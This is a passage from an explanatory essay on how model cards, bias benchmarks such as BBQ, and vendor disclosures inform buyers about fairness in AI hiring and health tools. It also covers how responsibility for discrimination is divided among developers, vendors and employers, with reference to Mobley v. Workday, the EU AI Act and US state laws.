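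Letting the vendor choose which employers' records are audited could undermine even a carefully limited certificate. The vendor could leave out the employers with the worst ratios, which would make the published range too narrow. The auditor should instead draw employers at random from a full list of the vendor's customers and report how many refused to take part.

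## What model cards can tell a buyer about fairness

A *model card* is a document in which a developer describes a model, its intended uses and its test results. Developers usually publish their cards, so a buyer can read one before speaking to a vendor. How much the buyer learns about fairness depends on whether the card links each result to a use. The original design for model cards included these links, but the bias results in recent cards for general-purpose models have little connection to the decisions a business would make with those models.

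### The original design

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers describe each model on a card of one or two pages. They were responding to systematic errors discovered only after release, such as face recognition that worked badly for darker-skinned women. The developer first states the intended uses and users, and *out-of-scope* uses that a customer might try by mistake. The developer then lists what could change the model's performance, including the people it is used on, the cameras or other instruments, and surroundings such as lighting. Next come results for each group, with margins of error, and the reasons for choosing particular measures and thresholds. The card ends with caveats, such as groups missing from the test data.

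The card also reports results for combinations of groups. To explain why, Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit by Black women against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, so it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were all White and the Black factory workers were all men. Pooling all women together and all Black people together hid the exclusion of Black women, much as pooling hid the problem in the pymetrics data.

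Mitchell and colleagues tied a model's results to its uses because the importance of each kind of error is "system, product and context dependent". They recommend that digital model cards include a slider showing the results at any threshold. A police force could have used one to see how the disparities in its face-matching software grew as the threshold fell.

One of the paper's two example cards is for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists finding happy moments in an album as an intended use and detecting emotions as an unsuitable one. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong more often for older men than for other groups, and it also missed more smiles among men overall. The card includes a warning that the test did not cover race or skin type. The other card compares two versions of a model that detects toxic comments. The first version did badly on comments containing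 words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better, so a buyer who relied on the wrong version's card would have been misled.

Developers can define a model's intended use as broadly as they like, and a broad enough definition makes the link between the reported results and that use meaningless. Mitchell and colleagues also admitted that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended outside audits in addition to the cards.

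### What developers publish now

A general-purpose model has no single use for a model card to report on. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the guidance for model cards predates such models and concentrates on older kinds of test. It also criticises a format that documents whole AI services, because readers need to separate evidence about the underlying model from properties of the service around it. A buyer needs both kinds of information, since it will use the whole service but may later want to know whether the model or the rest of the service caused a disparity.

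Developers of the largest models now publish *system cards*, which cover the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 is more than 50 pages long. Its bias section takes up less than a page and contains a single test, which compares answers to users with men's and women's names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its next major model, has no bias section between the sections on monitoring and severe risks, where the GPT-5.6 card had one.

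Anthropic reports in the summary of its Claude Sonnet 5 model card that the model performs similarly to earlier ones on prompts about "bias and integrity". An existing customer can infer that an upgrade is unlikely to change much on those tests, but a new customer can't learn from this comparison how biased any of these models is.

Developers also use "bias" to mean political slant. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, OpenAI tested GPT-5's objectivity on 500 prompts. A model could discuss elections even-handedly and still rate job applicants differently by race, so a buyer should check which meaning a developer intends.

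A model card can also change after a buyer reads it. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card several times in the month after publication, once to correct health scores from tests it had misconfigured. A buyer that relies on a card should therefore save a copy of the version it read.

### What a BBQ score means

Each item in the BBQ benchmark gives a model a short scene and a question about it. An invented item in the same format might describe a restaurant manager who asks two waiters, aged 67 and 24, to start using a new booking system. The question is who had trouble with it, and the possible answers are the older waiter, the younger waiter and "cannot be determined". The third answer is correct because the scene doesn't include that information, and a model that chooses the older waiter is relying on a stereotype.

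A second version adds that the younger waiter kept losing bookings while the older one learned the system in an hour. The younger waiter is now the correct answer, and the item tests whether the model answers from a stereotype instead of the stated facts. Other versions ask who found the system easy, so a model cannot do well by always naming the same person.

For scenes that don't contain the answer, the bias score is

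(2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name a person − 1) × share of questions answered wrongly

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the model always gives the stereotyped answer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 of these questions and correctly replies "cannot be determined" to 980. In the other 20 it names a person, and 18 of those answers fit the stereotype. The score is (2 × 18/20 − 1) × 0.02, or 0.016. The developer can truthfully report 98% accuracy and almost no bias, although nine in ten of the model's guesses fit the stereotype.

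A near-perfect score on both versions shows that the model can recognise when it lacks information and that it follows the facts when it has them. These abilities are useful in a chatbot. But an employer that asks a model to rank ten applicants doesn't offer "cannot be determined" as an answer, so the model has to choose in the cases where BBQ counts declining as correct.

BBQ's questions are based on stereotypes found in the United States, so a company in India would learn nothing about caste bias from the score. The questions have also been public since 2021, and a model may have been trained on them. If several models score close to 100%, BBQ can't help a buyer choose between them. Benchmark rankings are also only weakly linked to bias in tasks.

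A poor fairness score is more informative to a buyer than a good one. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models' patterns of bias on BBQ's age questions hardly changed when the prompt changed. If a model often picks the older person without evidence, an employer has good reason to check how it treats older applicants.

### Chatbot users with different names

In 2024, OpenAI researchers studied bias in ChatGPT, which people were already using. They measured *first-person fairness*, meaning fairness towards the person using the chatbot. ChatGPT may know a user's name, which often suggests the user's sex or ethnicity. The researchers took requests from real conversations, generated answers for users with different names, and had a language model judge whether the differences between the answers reflected harmful stereotypes. Human raters' judgements supported the language model's.

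In one example from an OpenAI study, a chatbot answered a request for simple "ECE" projects by suggesting early childhood education activities to Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to William. The study covered six models, 66 kinds of task, two genders and four racial groups, across millions of conversations. OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the differences in responses between names reflected a harmful stereotype.

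The study used requests from real users, so it weighted tasks by how often people asked for them, which a fixed benchmark cannot do. But it measured fairness to the user. When a recruiter pastes in fifty résumés, the user is the recruiter, not the applicants who could lose out, so an employer could not use the result to predict how ChatGPT would screen applicants.

OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 include later, narrower versions of the first-person fairness test. The GPT-5.6 version uses just over 600 prompts and compares only men's and women's names, with GPT-4o judging the answers. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary requests. It therefore divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use, and presents the final scores in a chart.

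Choosing prompts this way can make newer models look better than they are. Suppose two models each give biased answers to 1% of 60,000 ordinary prompts, and the prompts they fail on are unrelated. On a test made up of the 600 prompts the older model failed, 100% of its answers would be biased, compared with about 1% of the newer model's. Dividing by ten gives 10% and 0.1%, although the true rate for both is 1%. The distortion in OpenAI's test is probably much smaller, because models from the same company are likely to fail on some of the same prompts.

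OpenAI has a method that could bring the fairness test closer to real use. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's records, had the old and new models continue each one, and compared how often they misbehaved. A developer could similarly take recorded requests to assess people, change only the person's name, and compare the responses. OpenAI warns that its staff's tasks differ from its customers', and a fairness test would have the same problem unless customers let the developer use their records.

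### A compulsory card for health software

In January 2025, a US rule began requiring something like a model card for predictive tools in certified health records software. The certification programme is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review. If the software supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, the developer had to give users access to 31 pieces of information.

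HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that these include who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training and test data, and its use of demographic data. The full list also covers how fair the tool's predictions are in the developer's test data and, where results exist, in data from elsewhere and from the hospital's own patients. On paper, the list therefore comes closer than the language model cards to what a buyer needs.

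The requirement is still in force in early December 2026, but it will end on 28 December. The office that runs the programme published the change in October, in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the office had scaled back the overhaul it proposed in December 2025. The removal of the AI model cards survived, as Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports. (The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, not just from the cards.)

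Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the office's reasons for proposing to remove the cards: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and other regulators were responsible for safety and discrimination. Most people who commented opposed the removal. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software.

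The commenters have a point, because how often clinicians open a card is weak evidence of how much buyers rely on it. Suppose clinicians at a hospital use a tool 200,000 times a year, and its purchasing committee reads the card five times before deciding to buy. Those five readings would barely show up in the software's usage statistics, but they could determine whether the hospital used the tool at all. This example doesn't show that committees actually read the cards or reject tools because of them.

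In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that developers were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and the models' weekly downloads rose moderately. This increase is weak evidence about fairness, because downloaders may have valued a well-documented model without reading what its card said about bias.

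Hospitals can still ask for the 31 items in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to ask again whenever the vendor updates the model, and to record how often staff overrule a tool. In Texas, an AI system in a Medicare pilot approved 62% of treatment requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. So the clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the system had not.

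### Rewriting "no significant bias found"

Suppose a vendor's card for a tool that screens job applications has one line about fairness, "No significant bias found". The vendor tested the tool by submitting 400 old applications for call-centre jobs twice each, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The tool recommended 200 applications with men's names and 188 with women's. The name changed the decision on 40 applications, favouring the man in 26 and the woman in 14.

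The gap is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of √(40 − 12²/400) / 400, or about 1.6 points, so it is just short of statistical significance. The vendor's claim is true, but a buyer would learn far more from an entry like this one.

| | Card entry |
|---|---|
| Population | 400 applications in English for call-centre jobs at two UK employers, received in 2025 |
| Prompt and settings | Version 3.1 with the vendor's standard prompt, no description of the employer, one application at a time |
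| Decision rule | Recommend applicants who score 6 or more out of 10 (48.5% of the applications tested) |
| Measure | Share recommended with a man's name minus share recommended with a woman's name |
| Result and uncertainty | 50% against 47%, a gap of 3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 6.1 |
| Untested uses | Other jobs and languages, rewritten prompts, ranked lists, stricter cut-offs, and differences by race, age or disability |
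| What the deployer must check | Results with its own prompt and cut-off, selection rates among its real applicants, and how often recruiters overrule the tool in each group |

The buyer can now see that the test was too small to rule out a 6-point advantage for men. The vendor would have needed about 870 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points. An employer that interviews only one applicant in ten can also see that the result doesn't cover how it would use the model.

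In the entry, the vendor asks the deployer to check real selection rates because swapping names tests only the effect of the name. For example, women who apply may have more career breaks than the men, and the tool may penalise those breaks whatever name is on the application. The vendor's test would miss this, since both versions of each application have the same career history.

A vendor that sells a tool for a particular kind of job has what it needs to write such an entry, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't, because it has no applicants and no cut-off. The developer could still publish the results of name-swapping tests across several common tasks, prompts and selection rates, so vendors and deployers know which settings to test first.

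## Who should answer for fairness along the supply chain

Each company in the supply chain should answer for the choices it controls. That rule isn't enough, because the company that can detect a disparity often can't fix it. For example, an employer may discover that a screening tool rejects women with career breaks, but only the vendor can change how the tool scores those breaks. Dividing responsibility therefore requires deciding both what the companies must tell each other and who must compensate applicants who are harmed.

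### The case for each company

The developer of a general-purpose model can fix a shared flaw once for everyone. Suppose 500 employers use screening products built on the same model. If each audited the model with 2,000 pairs of applications, they would process a million pairs in total, and many would find the same flaw but be unable to remove it. The developer could find it with far less work and remove it for all 500. Karvonen and Marks's experiment suggests that this can work, since removing a model's representations of race and sex closed gaps that arose with different employers and instructions.

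But a developer has to know which behaviour is a flaw. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model altered so that it never produces racially discriminatory language. Such a model might be useless for finding old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or living in a house. A developer also has no control over an employer's cut-off. If it were liable for every unfair use, it might ban use of the model for hiring in its terms of service, and employers who ignored the ban would get no help from the developer.

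The product vendor knows what its tool is for. It writes the default prompt, chooses what the score predicts and often suggests a cut-off. An employer without technical staff will probably keep all three. A vendor may also be able to compare its customers. Bommasani and colleagues were able to find the 82 positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants because pymetrics held records from all its clients.

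How much a vendor can see depends partly on its contracts, though. Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications, told a court that its contracts prohibit it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order. It could see which customers had switched on its AI features, and could look up the scores those features gave if a customer agreed. A law requiring vendors to monitor results would have to change such contracts, and would give vendors more access to applicants' personal data.

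The deployer makes the decision, so discrimination law has traditionally started with the employer. The deployer also chooses the population and the cut-off, and it alone learns how the people it hires perform. UK police chiefs chose to return to a lower face-matching threshold, and no improvement in the supplier's paperwork would have prevented that. But a firm with ten applicants a year from one group can't measure a disparity, and Barcelona's employment agency couldn't find out how its vendor ranked candidates. The deployer can therefore carry the main duty for fairness only if its vendor is required to help.

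### How a shared duty can disappear

If all three companies have a duty, each can assume that another has done the work. In a 2023 paper on accountability in algorithmic supply chains, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh describe an *accountability horizon*, the point beyond which a company cannot see who else is involved or what they do. A developer may know its direct customers but not its customers' customers. An employer may not know which company's model its screening product uses.

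David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found a similar problem among the people who build AI systems. For a paper also published in 2023, they interviewed 27 AI engineers about the questions in responsible AI guidelines. The engineers often thought that answering these questions was beyond their power or not their job. Because software is built in modules, an engineer working on one can easily believe that harm is the concern of whoever builds the module before or after it.

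Neither paper measured how often this leaves a victim without a remedy. The problem does not justify giving one company the whole duty, because that company would still lack information and control. An older legal solution lets the injured person claim the full amount from any responsible company and leaves the companies to divide the cost. This protects the victim, but a large vendor can use its contracts to push the cost onto small customers.

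### Duties without a known use

Raman and colleagues propose dividing duties according to what each company can know. They define a *provider* as a company that makes a general-purpose model available for others to use, even if another company trained it. A *deployer* builds a model into an application for customers or for its own staff. They ask providers and deployers for information rather than asking them to meet a fixed target, such as an impact ratio of 0.8, because nobody can choose the right target for a general-purpose model without knowing how it will be used.

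Providers would have the lighter duties. They should correct obvious faults, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive. They should also study how their own decisions affect fairness later, including which biases from initial training remain after fine-tuning, what kind and amount of fine-tuning reduces them, and whether safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. A provider that can't afford this research should publish enough for outsiders to do it.

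Providers should also disclose who uses their models and in what fields. Otherwise, when an application discriminates, an investigator can't tell whether the cause is the original model, a change the deployer made, or the use of the model for something it wasn't suited to. The companies can then blame each other and leave the problem unfixed. Raman and colleagues add that a list of users would show when many employers, landlords and schools rely on the same model and could therefore reject the same people repeatedly.

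Deployers are closer to the people affected, so they would have to disclose more:

- which social groups their users belong to
- what the application remembers about users and how it adapts to them
- what the application is for, and whether the deployer has modified the model

Data on group membership can put people such as non-citizens at risk if it is made public, so deployers could restrict it to auditors and regulators.

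Deployers would also have to test their systems before and after release, on real and artificial data, and with both their own staff and outsiders. A benchmark is typically an internal test on artificial data before release. It may detect a difference in a model's outputs but can't reveal that recruiters ignore half the recommendations. Public complaints come from real use, but they miss harms that the victims can't recognise. A rejected applicant, for example, rarely knows how the employer treated anybody else.

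Raman and colleagues would choose which systems to regulate based on how serious the decision is, whether people can avoid the system, how many people it affects and which groups bear the harm. They would not use the computing power spent on training, because even a simple statistical formula can discriminate severely in lending. They would also expect more from large companies than from small ones.

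The scheme suits a general-purpose model better than a hiring product. It classes both a vendor that builds a screening tool on someone else's model and an employer that uses a model for its own hiring as deployers, so it doesn't separate their duties. It also covers the groups that users belong to, but in hiring the user is a recruiter, and an auditor would need to know the applicants' groups.

Providers' duties are light because researchers know little about how a model's biases carry over into applications. In the conference version of the paper, Raman and colleagues suggest that better research may eventually justify giving more responsibility to companies earlier in the chain. Some of that research now exists. Sivakumar and colleagues found that a model's pattern of bias across occupations mostly persisted when they changed the prompt, so a regulator could already reasonably require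 developers to publish such patterns.

Information also doesn't force anyone to act, as the UK police's choice of threshold showed. Raman and colleagues accept that transparency doesn't guarantee accountability. They leave out targets for results because the use is unknown, but once an employer starts using a screening tool for a particular job, the use is known and a law can set a standard for the results as well as for the paperwork.

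### *Mobley v. Workday*

A US lawsuit is testing whether job applicants can hold a software vendor responsible for discrimination in hiring. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that every employer rejected him, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He claims that Workday's screening tools have a *disparate impact* by race, age and disability, meaning that they disadvantage some groups whether or not anyone intended them to.

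The court dismissed the first version of Mobley's complaint. According to the law firm Proskauer, one problem was that he hadn't said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture. He rewrote the complaint, and Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

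Federal discrimination laws count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers hand it a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or software performs it. She contrasted this with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by birthdate and filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent because it takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

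At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor whose hiring tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without employers knowing. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the filter. Lin concluded that if vendors couldn't be liable as agents, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case. Critics of shared responsibility worry about this gap.

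The ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true, and she dismissed his claims that Workday discriminated intentionally and that it was an employment agency.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a group lawsuit over age discrimination. The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) distinguishes Workday's own AI from rules that employers set. The group includes people whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically. A "low" rating from a feature that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting could count. The group excludes people whom the software screened only by criteria that the employer alone had chosen.

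Workday objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers. Lin replied that this happens in nearly every large disparate-impact case, and that statistics can still establish the net effect of a common policy. She left open whether Workday's AI works uniformly.

Courts now have to deal with the disagreement between the built-in and in-use views. If the AI disadvantages older people in much the same way at every employer, they can reasonably sue Workday together. If each employer's settings determine the result, they may have to sue separately, and few could afford to. A figure pooled across employers could mislead the court. It could hide failures at particular employers, as pooling did at pymetrics, or show a disparity that exists at no employer, if older people mostly apply to employers that reject more applicants of all ages.

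### Who has the evidence

Mobley's lawyers have had trouble getting the records needed to settle the question. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. The court decided that Workday didn't control the data because it had no legal right to demand it from its customers. The lawyers had also demanded data from other companies, some of which told them to get it from Workday. The court encouraged everyone to cooperate.

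The magistrate judge also let Workday keep its bias tests secret. Lawyers had selected the data for the tests to give legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but the judge held that this did not waive confidentiality. A vendor can therefore tell buyers that it tests for bias while keeping the results from people who say the product harmed them.

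The court did order Workday to give the applicants the reports on its workforce that it prepares for federal agencies, because Workday screens its own job applicants with the same tools.

In November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants obtained don't include it.

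Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is a weak comparison because people who join such a lawsuit have usually been unsuccessful almost everywhere. If employers without the feature rejected them 98% of the time, the feature could raise their rejection rate by at most two percentage points, however biased it was.

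Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet established in court whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### When an employer becomes a provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, divides duties more explicitly. The company that puts a hiring system on the market is its provider and carries most of them. Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's role if it:

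- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk

An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants could meet the third condition. It would then have to carry out the Act's conformity assessment itself, which few employers could do well. The original provider must supply the necessary information and technical help, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of use, leaving the employer responsible for a model it can't inspect.

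An employer that only moves a cut-off within the range its vendor planned for would normally remain a deployer, even if the change lowers the impact ratio from 0.9 to 0.7. Article 26 still requires it to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must check that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell candidates that it is using the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

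Under Article 27, some deployers must also describe in advance whom a system will affect, how it might harm them, and what the deployer will do if it does. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must carry out this *fundamental rights impact assessment*. Barcelona's employment agency would have to complete one before using a high-risk hiring system, but an ordinary private employer using the same product to make the same decisions would not.

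Article 53 covers developers of general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025, more than two years before the rules for hiring systems. Developers must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. The minimum list includes the intended tasks, acceptable uses, the format of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. A separate list for regulators adds the methods the developer used to detect bias in its data. Neither list specifically requires results from tests of how the model treats different groups.

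A vendor can try to obtain those results by contract. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. But a small vendor has little bargaining power with one of the largest AI developers, so the Act would work better if its minimum list included bias test results.

### State laws and federal retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI law, in its original form, required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions. Developers had to tell deployers how they had tested a system for discrimination and what risks they knew of. If they learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, they had 90 days to notify the state's attorney general and known deployers. Deployers had to assess the system every year, explain unfavourable decisions and offer a way to appeal.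 A deployer with fewer than 50 employees could avoid some of these duties if it used the system as intended and didn't train it on its own data.

That division fits the evidence well, because it requires companies to pass test results down the chain and excuses firms too small to produce their own. But lawmakers postponed the law from February to June 2026 while they argued about rewriting it, so companies should check the current text before relying on these provisions.

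California has instead adapted its existing employment law. Rules in force since October 2025 clarify that a company that screens applicants with an automated system can count as the employer's agent. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. In a discrimination case, a court can consider whether a company tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. This gives companies a reason to test and to reveal good results, but a company with bad results may still try to keep them confidential.

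In June 2026, Judge Lin let the California claims against Workday continue. She held that a vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring, so the applicants' claims against it don't depend on whether its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

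Federal policy has moved the other way. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion attacking the constitutional basis for such claims under Title VII, the main law on race and sex discrimination at work. The opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind judges. In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the separate age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

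Private lawsuits therefore matter more than they did, but they are a poor replacement for a regulator, which can demand records before it has a case and can examine several companies at once. Mobley sued in 2023, and his lawyers were still arguing about access to applicant data three years later.

### One disparity with several causes

Suppose an employer screens job applicants with a product whose vendor rents a language model from a developer. The employer interviews 18% of applicants from group A and 12% of those from group B, an impact ratio of 0.67. To find out why, the employer asks the vendor to rerun the same applications through the product, changing one setting at a time.

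| Stage | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's standard prompt, cut-off that admits half of group A | 50% | 47% | 0.94 |
| Employer's own prompt, same share of group A | 50% | 44% | 0.88 |
| Employer's own prompt, cut-off that admits a fifth of group A | 20% | 16% | 0.80 |
| After recruiters decide whom to interview | 18% | 12% | 0.67 |

The vendor could truthfully say that its product has a ratio of 0.94 with standard settings, and the employer that it never set the product to favour anyone. The recruiters interviewed 90% of the people recommended from group A and 75% of those from group B, which caused the largest single fall in the ratio.

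How much each step lowers the ratio depends on the order of the steps, so it is a poor basis for dividing the blame. If the vendor had tightened the cut-off first, with its standard prompt, the product might have recommended 20% of group A and 18% of group B, a ratio of 0.90. Changing the prompt would then have lowered the ratio from 0.90 to 0.80, instead of from 0.94 to 0.88. The prompt and the strict cut-off jointly caused part of the drop, so that part can't be assigned to only one of them.

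The gap in the first row also needs explaining. Applicants in group B might have fewer of the required qualifications, or the model might undervalue the ones they have. A name-swapping test can detect only whether the model responds to the names themselves. To explain the rest of the gap, the employer needs evidence about who does the job well.

The table below assigns each likely cause to the companies that can deal with it.

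| Cause of the disparity | Who can detect it | Who can fix it | What information must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model favours one group across many tasks | The developer, or the vendor within its product | The developer by changing the model, or the vendor by replacing it | Developer to vendor: results by group, task and prompt. Vendor to developer: cases that fail |
| The score predicts the wrong thing, such as biased ratings by supervisors | The vendor and employer together | The vendor | Vendor to employer: what the score predicts. Employer to vendor: how it defines good work |
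| The employer's prompt enlarges the gap | The employer, if the product lets it run name-swapping tests | The employer | Vendor to employer: which prompts it has tested, and a way to test others |
| A strict cut-off turns a small gap into a large one | Either, by simulating the selection | The employer | Vendor to employer: the spread of scores in each group |
| The applicants differ from those in the vendor's test | The employer, by comparing the two | The vendor by retraining, or the employer by limiting its use of the tool | Vendor to employer: a description of the test sample. Employer to vendor: totals for its applicants |
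| Recruiters follow the advice more often for one group | The employer | The employer | Vendor to employer: a record of every recommendation |
| A new version of the model behaves differently | The developer or vendor | The developer or vendor | Notice before the change, with results for both versions |
| Many employers reject the same people | A vendor with many customers, or a regulator if they use different vendors | Developers and vendors | Developers and vendors to regulator: who uses each model |

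The employer can change the prompt, the cut-off and its recruiters' habits, but it usually needs information from the vendor first. The vendor can change what the score predicts, but it may need employers to tell it how people performed.

An applicant can't tell which row of the table applies to her, so she should be able to claim against the employer, which made the decision and holds the records, without first proving which company caused the disparity. The employer should be able to recover the cost from the vendor if the product caused the disparity, and the vendor should be able to recover it from the developer if the model did. Applicants also need a direct claim against a vendor whose own AI screened them out, as Lin has allowed, because an employer may know nothing about the flaw or be unable to pay.

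Holding companies responsible for fairness doesn't work if they can keep the evidence to themselves. The magistrate judge protected Workday's bias tests partly because the company had run them to get legal advice rather than for business purposes. If the law required vendors to give their customers test results for each group, those tests would have an obvious business purpose, and vendors would find it much harder to keep them secret in court.
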